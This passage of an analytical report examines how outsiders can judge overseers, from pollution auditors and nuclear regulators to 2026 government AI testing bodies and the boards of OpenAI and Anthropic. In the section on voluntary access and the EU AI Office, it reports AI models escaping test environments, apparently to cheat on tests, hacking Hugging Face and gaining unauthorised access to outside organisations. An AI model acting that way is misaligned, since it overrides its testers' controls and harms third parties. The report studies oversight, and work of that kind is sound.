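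Emissions fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The drop came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends on a few very high readings, and fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1%.

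Better information led only the worst polluters to clean up, probably because they had reason to expect a serious penalty from the Board. When the Board's own inspectors found emissions more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much the back-checks achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think some of the changes would fail without the others. For example, an auditor might take the higher pay and carry on as before if nobody checked the readings. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

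Outsiders could have suspected the old system before the trial. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) reports that manufacturers complained the Board had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the state's High Court kept the audits and ordered the Board to use the data.

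In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment in national rules, but those rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's jobs. If companies can still pick their auditors for some of this work, the old conflict of interest will remain in those audits.

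For AI, a public body could assign evaluators to companies at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. Repeating a test should be easier than re-measuring smoke, because a company can preserve the exact version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But random assignment achieves little if only two or three evaluators are capable of the work. If the second team uses only the same tests, it will miss the same problems, so it should also design some of its own.

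### Measuring the harm independently

Sometimes an outsider can directly measure what inspections are supposed to control. In China, local officials used to collect air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. The officials had reason to report low figures because their promotion depended partly on meeting targets. From about 2012, the central government had monitoring stations send it their readings automatically in real time.

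In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) studied this change at 654 stations in 123 cities. They compared readings of PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across, from just before and just after each city automated. Real pollution should not jump on the day an office changes how it sends data, so a sudden jump in the reported figures, after adjusting for weather and season, is a sign that the earlier ones were too low.

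Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre after automation, which was 35% of the average after the change and more than 50% of the lower figures officials had been reporting. Satellite measurements of particles in the air showed no such jump, and the stations kept the same PM10 equipment. Of the 74 cities for which the researchers could estimate the change separately, 33 showed a statistically significant rise, compared with about two expected by chance.

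Deliberate falsification may not explain the whole rise, because automation also brought stricter rules on completeness, such as requiring at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12. Officials could have left out the dirtiest hours on purpose, but some gaps may have been innocent. Either way, the old figures were misleading. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been underestimating the danger, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time.

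Automation did not end the problem either. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared official readings of fine particles (PM2.5) from 2015 to 2017 with readings from US diplomatic buildings in five Chinese cities. In four of the cities, they found evidence that official stations systematically reported less pollution than the American ones when the air was especially bad.

Outsiders also had an early warning from the American monitors. In 2008, about four years before automation began, the US embassy in Beijing started publishing hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official figures.

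An AI regulator could look for a similar jump if companies had to switch from writing their own incident reports to sending certain records automatically. A rise in reported incidents on the day of the switch would suggest the companies had been under-reporting, unless they had also released a new model or gained many users at the same time. The regulator would also need an equivalent of the satellite, such as complaints that users send straight to a public body. Even then, the records would reveal little about a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

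### Reviews by other experts

In a peer review, experts from similar bodies examine an overseer's laws, procedures and staff. They can ask much better questions than most outsiders, but they usually depend on the overseer for documents and interviews.

In June 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency brought a team of foreign regulators to Tokyo for about a week to review Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The reviewers found a comprehensive legal framework and judged NISA to be effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, but suggested the law could make this clearer. They also advised NISA to clarify its role relative to a second safety body and to keep its relations with industry frank but formal.

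On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had not made the company fix this. The government abolished NISA that September and set up a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

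The parliamentary investigators had the benefit of hindsight. The 2007 team had noticed the two weaknesses that later mattered most, NISA's legal position and its relations with industry, but treated them as matters for improvement. A peer review would have been more like a test if the reviewers had picked a few known hazards, including tsunamis, and checked NISA's files to see what the agency had made the companies do about each one.

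Outsiders had reasons to doubt NISA before the review. It was publicly known to be part of the economy ministry. In 2002 it revealed that TEPCO had falsified safety records, but a whistleblower had written to the ministry two years earlier, and officials had passed his name to the company.

Australia went further and set up a permanent body to review its financial regulators. A public inquiry into misconduct by banks recommended this in 2019, and parliament created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority in 2021. It assesses the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices companies and markets, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. It cannot give orders to either regulator or review their individual decisions.

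The authority's first report, in 2022, found ASIC generally effective and capable in the areas it had examined, which included licensing and surveillance but not enforcement. It also found ASIC weak in its use of data and technology. In July 2024 a Senate committee that had examined ASIC's investigations and enforcement concluded that ASIC was failing and recommended splitting it up. Both conclusions could be right, because the two reviews examined different work. A reader who saw only the first report's headline might have thought the report covered everything ASIC does.

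The authority originally had to review each regulator every two years. In 2024, after it had reviewed each one only once, parliament lengthened the interval to five years. A serious problem that starts soon after a review could now go unexamined for almost five years, although the longer interval also gives regulators more time to act on each review and reduces the staff time spent on reviews.

Shipton (2025), in *The Regulatory State*, argues that regulators need more outside scrutiny because they have no competitors to push them to improve. Shipton chaired ASIC until 2021, so he knows the problem well but may also want to spread the blame for regulatory failures. He complains that parliamentary committees tend to pursue whatever is politically topical, and that most measures of regulators count activity instead of results. A reviewer who uses such measures could easily rate a busy but ineffective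 regulator highly.

AI testing bodies could invite their counterparts abroad to review them. The reviewers should choose which past evaluations to examine, repeat some of the tests, and bring a few models with known faults for the host to test. The review should also happen before anything goes wrong, unlike ESMA's review of BaFin, which followed Wirecard's collapse.

### Cost, law, trust and the tester

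Tests can be worth more than they cost. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Covert tests can be slow. The GAO's 2022 report took more than three years, including a ten-month break during the pandemic. An assessor with little money could start with ten planted faults and pay for more only if the overseer does well, since a very weak overseer will usually fail a short test.

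Covert tests can also be illegal or dangerous. The GAO was working for Congress, but a private group that forged a radioactive materials licence would probably be committing a crime. Even the GAO abandoned a planned test of customs checks, partly because some sellers would not use the shipper it had vetted. Private groups can still compare official figures with their own measurements, as the American embassy did. For AI, the evaluator and the companies could agree in advance to surprise tests without knowing when they will happen. The tester should choose flaws that would do little harm if a model escaped the tester's control.

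Some overseers will take a covert test as an insult, and staff who fear a trap may become slower or treat honest applicants as suspects. This may be avoidable. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use, even though they knew about the back-checks, although the better pay surely helped. It seems wise to use early results to fix procedures rather than punish individuals, because an examiner who expects to lose their job over one missed fault has good reason to hide others.

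The tester may also be incompetent or biased, and hiring a second tester to check the first raises the same doubts about the second. Instead, two testers can examine the same cases separately and compare their findings. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second tester found half of the first one's faults, and the first found two-thirds of the second one's. If they work independently, these fractions estimate their detection rates, and there are about 30 faults in total (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together they found 25, so about five remain. The true number will be higher if both testers tend to miss the same difficult faults, so they should come from different organisations and use different methods.

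## Government AI safety bodies in 2026

No covert test or back-check of a government AI safety body seems to be public, so outsiders have to judge these bodies by their budgets, appointments and publications, and by what companies and governments do with their findings. Three of them work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The US Commerce Department runs a testing centre called CAISSI, which was named CAISI until autumn 2026. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Union has the AI Office, the only one of the three that can compel a company to cooperate.

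### The American centre's year

The US AI Safety Institute opened under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff test American companies' models under voluntary agreements and also evaluate Chinese models.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a respected researcher, had worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Energy Department, replaced him. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and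 technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, in a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. A week later, the press reported that the administration was reining in the centre, which had orders to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let the centre continue its work and publish where possible,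 because companies and outside researchers benefit from its results.

Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman became acting head while still running NIST. In August, Ro Khanna, writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), who work on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the loss of both directors, the missing web page and the halt to the centre's reports.

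In an order of 29 September, Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Renaming a body does not reduce its capacity, but this was the centre's third name in about 16 months, which makes its record harder to follow.

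On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story). The centre still had only an acting head nearly 16 weeks after Fall's resignation.

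Outsiders could have followed most of these events as they happened, except that in April they had no way of knowing White House officials were being offered a share in running the centre. That offer probably mattered more than anything on the centre's website.

### What the centre still does

Reports of the centre's budget differ because some leave out a loan. ABC News gives $10 million a year, which is what Congress provides. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. As a result, ABC News puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's and Transformer puts it at almost six times, though both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to how many people the centre can afford to keep, since the loan will run out.

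Transformer reports that observers widely rate the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what their developers intend. Two people familiar with the centre said it was still testing frontier models as it always had.

The centre has published assessments of three Chinese models since the June instruction, so the claim that it has stopped publishing is too broad. Its list of work on the NIST website includes all three, which cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In July, the centre and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Since the renaming, the centre has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do alone.

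The centre published a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart when it was still the AI Safety Institute, but the list seems to contain no 2026 assessment of an American company's model, even from before June. The June instruction may therefore have removed less from public view than the headlines suggested. Separately, Khanna's letter cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

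In October Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both good and harmful purposes, a subject chosen by government officials. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The work is useful, but the partnership began in February 2025, so a release 20 months later is weak evidence of how well the centre was working by then.

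Secrecy can also be justified. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and officials may take a classified warning more seriously than a public one. But secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing the centre's findings with what the government does next.

### Whether "bypassed" fits

The best evidence on whether the centre influences decisions comes from June, when the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and somebody reportedly briefed Fall on its technical capabilities. Transformer nonetheless concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and Cabinet members. The centre played a similarly minor role when the administration delayed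 and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Much of this account relies on people describing private discussions, so it could understate the influence of the test results.

If it is right, "bypassed" describes the centre better than "hollowed-out", because its staff can still test models and understand the results, but other people make the decisions without relying on them. The centre also never had much nominal capacity, since no law sets out its duties (some members of Congress want to change this) and no company has to obey it.

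The word implies that the centre's findings once influenced decisions, but there is little public evidence of that. Under Biden, the centre's agreements with companies were voluntary too. It may be more accurate to say that the centre had not yet gained much influence when its findings started to matter.

Moving the centre's officials to the White House could end the bypass. Some people think closeness to Trump would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Both could be right, and some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each of the first four steps of oversight works 80% of the time and the last, being heeded, works 10% of the time. The centre then helps correct about 4% of problems. If the move raises the last figure to 50%, the total rises to about 20%. Even if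 losing three senior people halves the remaining staff's ability to understand what they find, the total is still about 10%. But if staff also become so cautious that they raise only 20% of the problems they understand, the total drops below 3%, which is lower than before the move.

The move could also make the three officials influential advisers while the centre they left in the Commerce Department loses its capacity. The administration may soon have another way to bypass the centre. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the administration's plan for its new Super Intelligence Force, the force's head, Jay Clayton, may let leading companies set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November the administration had not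 said who would monitor it. Giving the centre that job, and publishing at least a summary of what it found, would be good evidence that the administration had stopped bypassing it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI does much the same work as its American counterpart, with more money. The government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, leaving out bias and free speech. Because this change of name came with a visible change of mandate, unlike those of its American counterpart, the lack of recent work on bias should not count as lost capacity.

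In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it grew so quickly because it can pay more than normal civil service rates, it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and its founders deliberately kept it free of much government bureaucracy. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

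Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute an unusually direct route to the top of government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. These links suggest that the American centre's move towards the White House may not be a bad sign in itself. Few people think the British institute is failing, despite the interim appointment, so the lack of a permanent director is weak evidence of lost capacity on its own.

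The main public evidence of its work is in companies' system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. This is good evidence that UK AISI can find and understand problems that the developers had not fully dealt with. It is weaker evidence that the American centre found nothing, because the centre may have reported its results privately, and the White House was restricting what it could publish at the time.

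System cards are also a selective record, since the company writes them. Suppose the institute reports ten faults, and the company fixes six and lists only those six in its card. A reader might conclude that the company fixed everything the institute reported. To learn what share of the faults was really fixed, somebody would have to compare the institute's original reports with the released model. That comparison could stay confidential until the company had fixed the faults, but the institute could publish the totals.

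The institute has no legal power to make a company fix a problem, allow more time for tests, block a release or impose a fine. It can warn the rest of government, which does have powers, and influence companies that care about their reputation. It was set up without enforcement powers, so it has not lost them. But a voter who reads that the government has tested a model could easily assume the government has also approved it.

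### What voluntary access leaves out

The British and American testers both depend on companies for access to models. Companies benefit from agreeing because they get free work from skilled testers and can cite it in public. But they also control which model the testers see, for how long, and whether they can examine its internal workings. In Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective, access to those internal workings may have determined whether testers found the objective.

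Testers who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their findings. Even without being captured, an institute might spend its limited time on faults that the company is likely to fix, or describe a serious fault more mildly than it would if it didn't need the company's cooperation. The problem would be worst with the companies that most needed scrutiny, because they would have the most to gain from refusing access.

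Models with open weights are an exception, because anyone can download their parameters and a government can test them without asking. This probably helps explain why Chinese models fill the American centre's list of recent assessments. Khanna's letter cites estimates that China is three to six months behind the United States in frontier AI, so the models that testers can examine most freely are usually not the ones in which a new danger could first appear.

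Voluntary access shortly before a release also gives government testers, however skilled, little chance of seeing accidents during a company's own earlier tests. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test. During other tests, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and a Google model got into the systems of three companies. The public learned about these incidents largely from the companies.

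### The EU AI Office

The AI Office does not have to rely on goodwill. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another, with fines behind them:

1. **Information (Article 91):** the office can require technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
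2. **Evaluation (Article 92):** if that is not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access that includes source code.
3. **Measures (Article 93):** it can require a company to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101):** the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

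Companies' duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This later deadline matters less with each new release, since frontier companies replace their models quickly.

### Whether the office has enough people

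Published staff numbers for the European Commission's AI Office vary because they cover different parts of it. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) counted 71 staff across the two units that enforce the rules on models, with about 40 more jobs due during 2027. The gap between 36 and 40 may come from different dates or ways of counting, and it hardly affects the conclusion.

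The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers, so the two units had at most 2.4 people per provider. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued for at least 200 people in the units, but they would have about 111 even with the new jobs.

Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, but hiring more of them is difficult. Recently advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, there is pressure to balance nationalities, and some candidates take other jobs during the months-long wait. At least two employees left for UK AISI in 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job stayed empty until summer 2026, when the office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. A panel of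 60 independent experts also supports the office and could help if enough of them have worked on frontier models.

The staff may still be able to understand what companies send them, and a small team may do well if it concentrates on the few companies with the most dangerous models. The quality of the office's first independent evaluation would be much better evidence of its capacity than another staff count, but the office does not appear to have published an evaluation.

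### Enforcement so far

The AI Office acted fairly quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, and asked providers of the riskiest models additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, found the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn about incidents that companies do not report.

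The office needs such channels. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to file a report required under the AI Act about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The duty to report applied by then, but the office could not yet punish a breach. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

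On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following month, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). British and American testers could only have made another voluntary request.

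The law may not cover these incidents. The AI Act regulates products that companies place on the market and exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers models still in testing. The Commission replies that providers of advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because an escaped model can do damage even if nobody has started selling it. But a court will have to interpret the text as written. If the companies win, the office will have a serious gap in its powers, which hiring more staff won't fix.

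By early December the office's known enforcement against frontier companies consisted of questions and warnings, with no fines or recalls. After only four months, the lack of harsher penalties is weak evidence that the office is timid. When the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the office's questions "a necessary first step" and said they would not be enough on their own.

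The office is too new for anyone to say it has lost capacity, and comparing it with its own past would reveal little. It could still become an example of isomorphic mimicry, with impressive legal powers but too few staff to use them. A reasonable check in August 2027 would be whether it has used compulsory access to complete an evaluation of a frontier model, and whether any company has changed a model or its testing as a result.

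### The three bodies compared

These are judgements about early December 2026, and several of them depend on a single article or on anonymous officials.

| Step | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Partial: voluntary access to American models, free access to open-weight ones | Partial: voluntary access | Partial: can compel access, but OpenAI did not report the May incident |
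| Understanding | Probably good: a small but respected technical staff | Good: testers found faults that companies credited in system cards | Unknown: no published evaluation of a frontier model |
| Deciding | Weak: an acting head, and White House control over publication | Unknown: internal decisions are mostly confidential | Some evidence: judged voluntary documents insufficient and demanded more |
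| Acting | No power to compel companies | No power to compel companies | Strong powers in law; only information requests known so far |
| Being heeded | Apparently little in June; unknown since the October plan | Partial: companies publish some findings, but the share they fix is unknown | Unknown: no result yet from the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic |

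## Boards and outside reviewers at AI companies

An AI company's board of directors is, on paper, its most powerful overseer. A board can usually dismiss the chief executive or stop a release without asking a regulator or a court, but it may be unable to use these powers. Directors meet a few times a year and get most of their information about the company from the managers they supervise. They also need staff and investors to keep the company running. A chief executive who helps choose directors can also help replace them.

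### What the law expects of a board

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law largely determines when their directors are liable for poor oversight. The main rule is the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Under this rule, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for learning about critical risks, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf and must show bad faith, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

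The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) what it means for a board to have no reporting system. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three customers, and the company had to recall all its products and close its factories for months. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit because it thought they were challenging how well the board's reporting system worked, rather than whether one existed, but the Supreme Court disagreed. According to JD Supra's summary of the ruling, the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. The shareholders also alleged that increasingly serious deficiencies had come to light before the outbreak, with no record that the board ever discussed them, according to Mondaq.

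Blue Bell's directors argued in their defence that government inspectors regularly visited its factories. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court rejected this argument because complying with regulations does not show that the board itself was monitoring anything. The court also doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family. Willkie (2019) quotes the court's reasoning that friendships "are meaningful to human beings" and affect how impartially people can act.

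Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over the 737 MAX. In September 2021 a judge let most of it proceed, finding that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and that it ignored red flags between that crash and the second one (The D&O Diary, 2021). The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) describes a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular time on its agenda to discuss it. Outsiders could have noticed the missing committee before either crash, because Boeing described its board committees in its annual proxy statement.

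Neither ruling followed a trial, so the judges assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Boeing's case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, and insurers paid it.

The doctrine sets a low bar, since directors mostly need only to have a system and not knowingly ignore it. A board that forms a safety committee, receives a quarterly report and records the discussion will probably pass, even if the report is wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their oversight so that they can produce the records if shareholders request them. That is sensible legal advice, but it also rewards the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. OpenAI and Anthropic have committees, policies and risk reports, so they would probably pass the part of the test that Blue Bell failed,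 but it is much less clear whether their boards could act on bad news.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and offered to hire them. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

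Helen Toner, one of those three, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI's account differs. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust. The firm found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that the dispute had not been about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board.

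The threat to leave was so effective partly because it threatened the directors' purpose as well as investors' money. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work at a company the directors did not control. The dismissal would have stood, but the board would have been overseeing an almost empty company. But the episode doesn't prove that every such attempt must fail. The directors gave employees little explanation for the dismissal, and a documented safety problem might have persuaded more of the staff to support them.

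Outsiders could have seen some of this weakness by October 2023. Three directors had left earlier that year without replacements, and the press was reporting a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees stood to lose a lot of money if a leadership dispute stopped the sale.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, the person whose decisions it would most need to question. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

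The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

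- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may observe the company board's meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

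These are unusually strong terms for a company committee, partly because state officials can enforce them. But the last condition allows nearly everyone else to sit on both boards, so when the Foundation's directors supervise the company's, they are mostly supervising themselves. The committee also gets most of its evidence from OpenAI's staff, much as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's employees.

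Little is known about how the committee has used its powers. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. No case of it halting a release seems to have become public since. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Managers can slow training without a committee, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI's committee is working.

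The lack of a public veto is also only weak evidence that the committee is failing. If employees know that it can stop a release, they may fix problems before it meets. OpenAI could help outsiders judge whether the committee is working by publishing how many releases it reviewed, delayed or changed each year, without naming the models.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, tried to avoid dependence on investors by giving a separate trust the right to choose most of its directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The Trust holds a special class of share that carries no right to profits. It can generally elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who fill a majority of the authorised board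 seats.

The Trust has used this right several times. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by early October 2026 its appointees were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

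The vacancy mattered because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. The Trust's directors could win a vote four to three with all seven seats filled, but with one of the Trust's four seats empty, the same disagreement would end three to three and Amodei would decide it. This weakness is easier to fix than most because the Trust can fill the seat itself, but an outsider who knew only that the Trust appoints most of the board would have missed it.

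The Trust's appointees also have little background in AI safety. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was Microsoft's finance chief, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. That may be too harsh, because someone who has taken drugs through clinical trials has experience holding back a product until the evidence is good enough. But such directors will depend heavily on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

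Anthropic's planned stock market listing would protect the company from outside investors and give its founders more control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose, so new investors could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

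If the founders care more about safety than the stock market does, this arrangement could make it easier for Anthropic to delay a profitable model. But it gives control of the board's remaining seats to the managers the board is supposed to oversee. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot fully check how this works.

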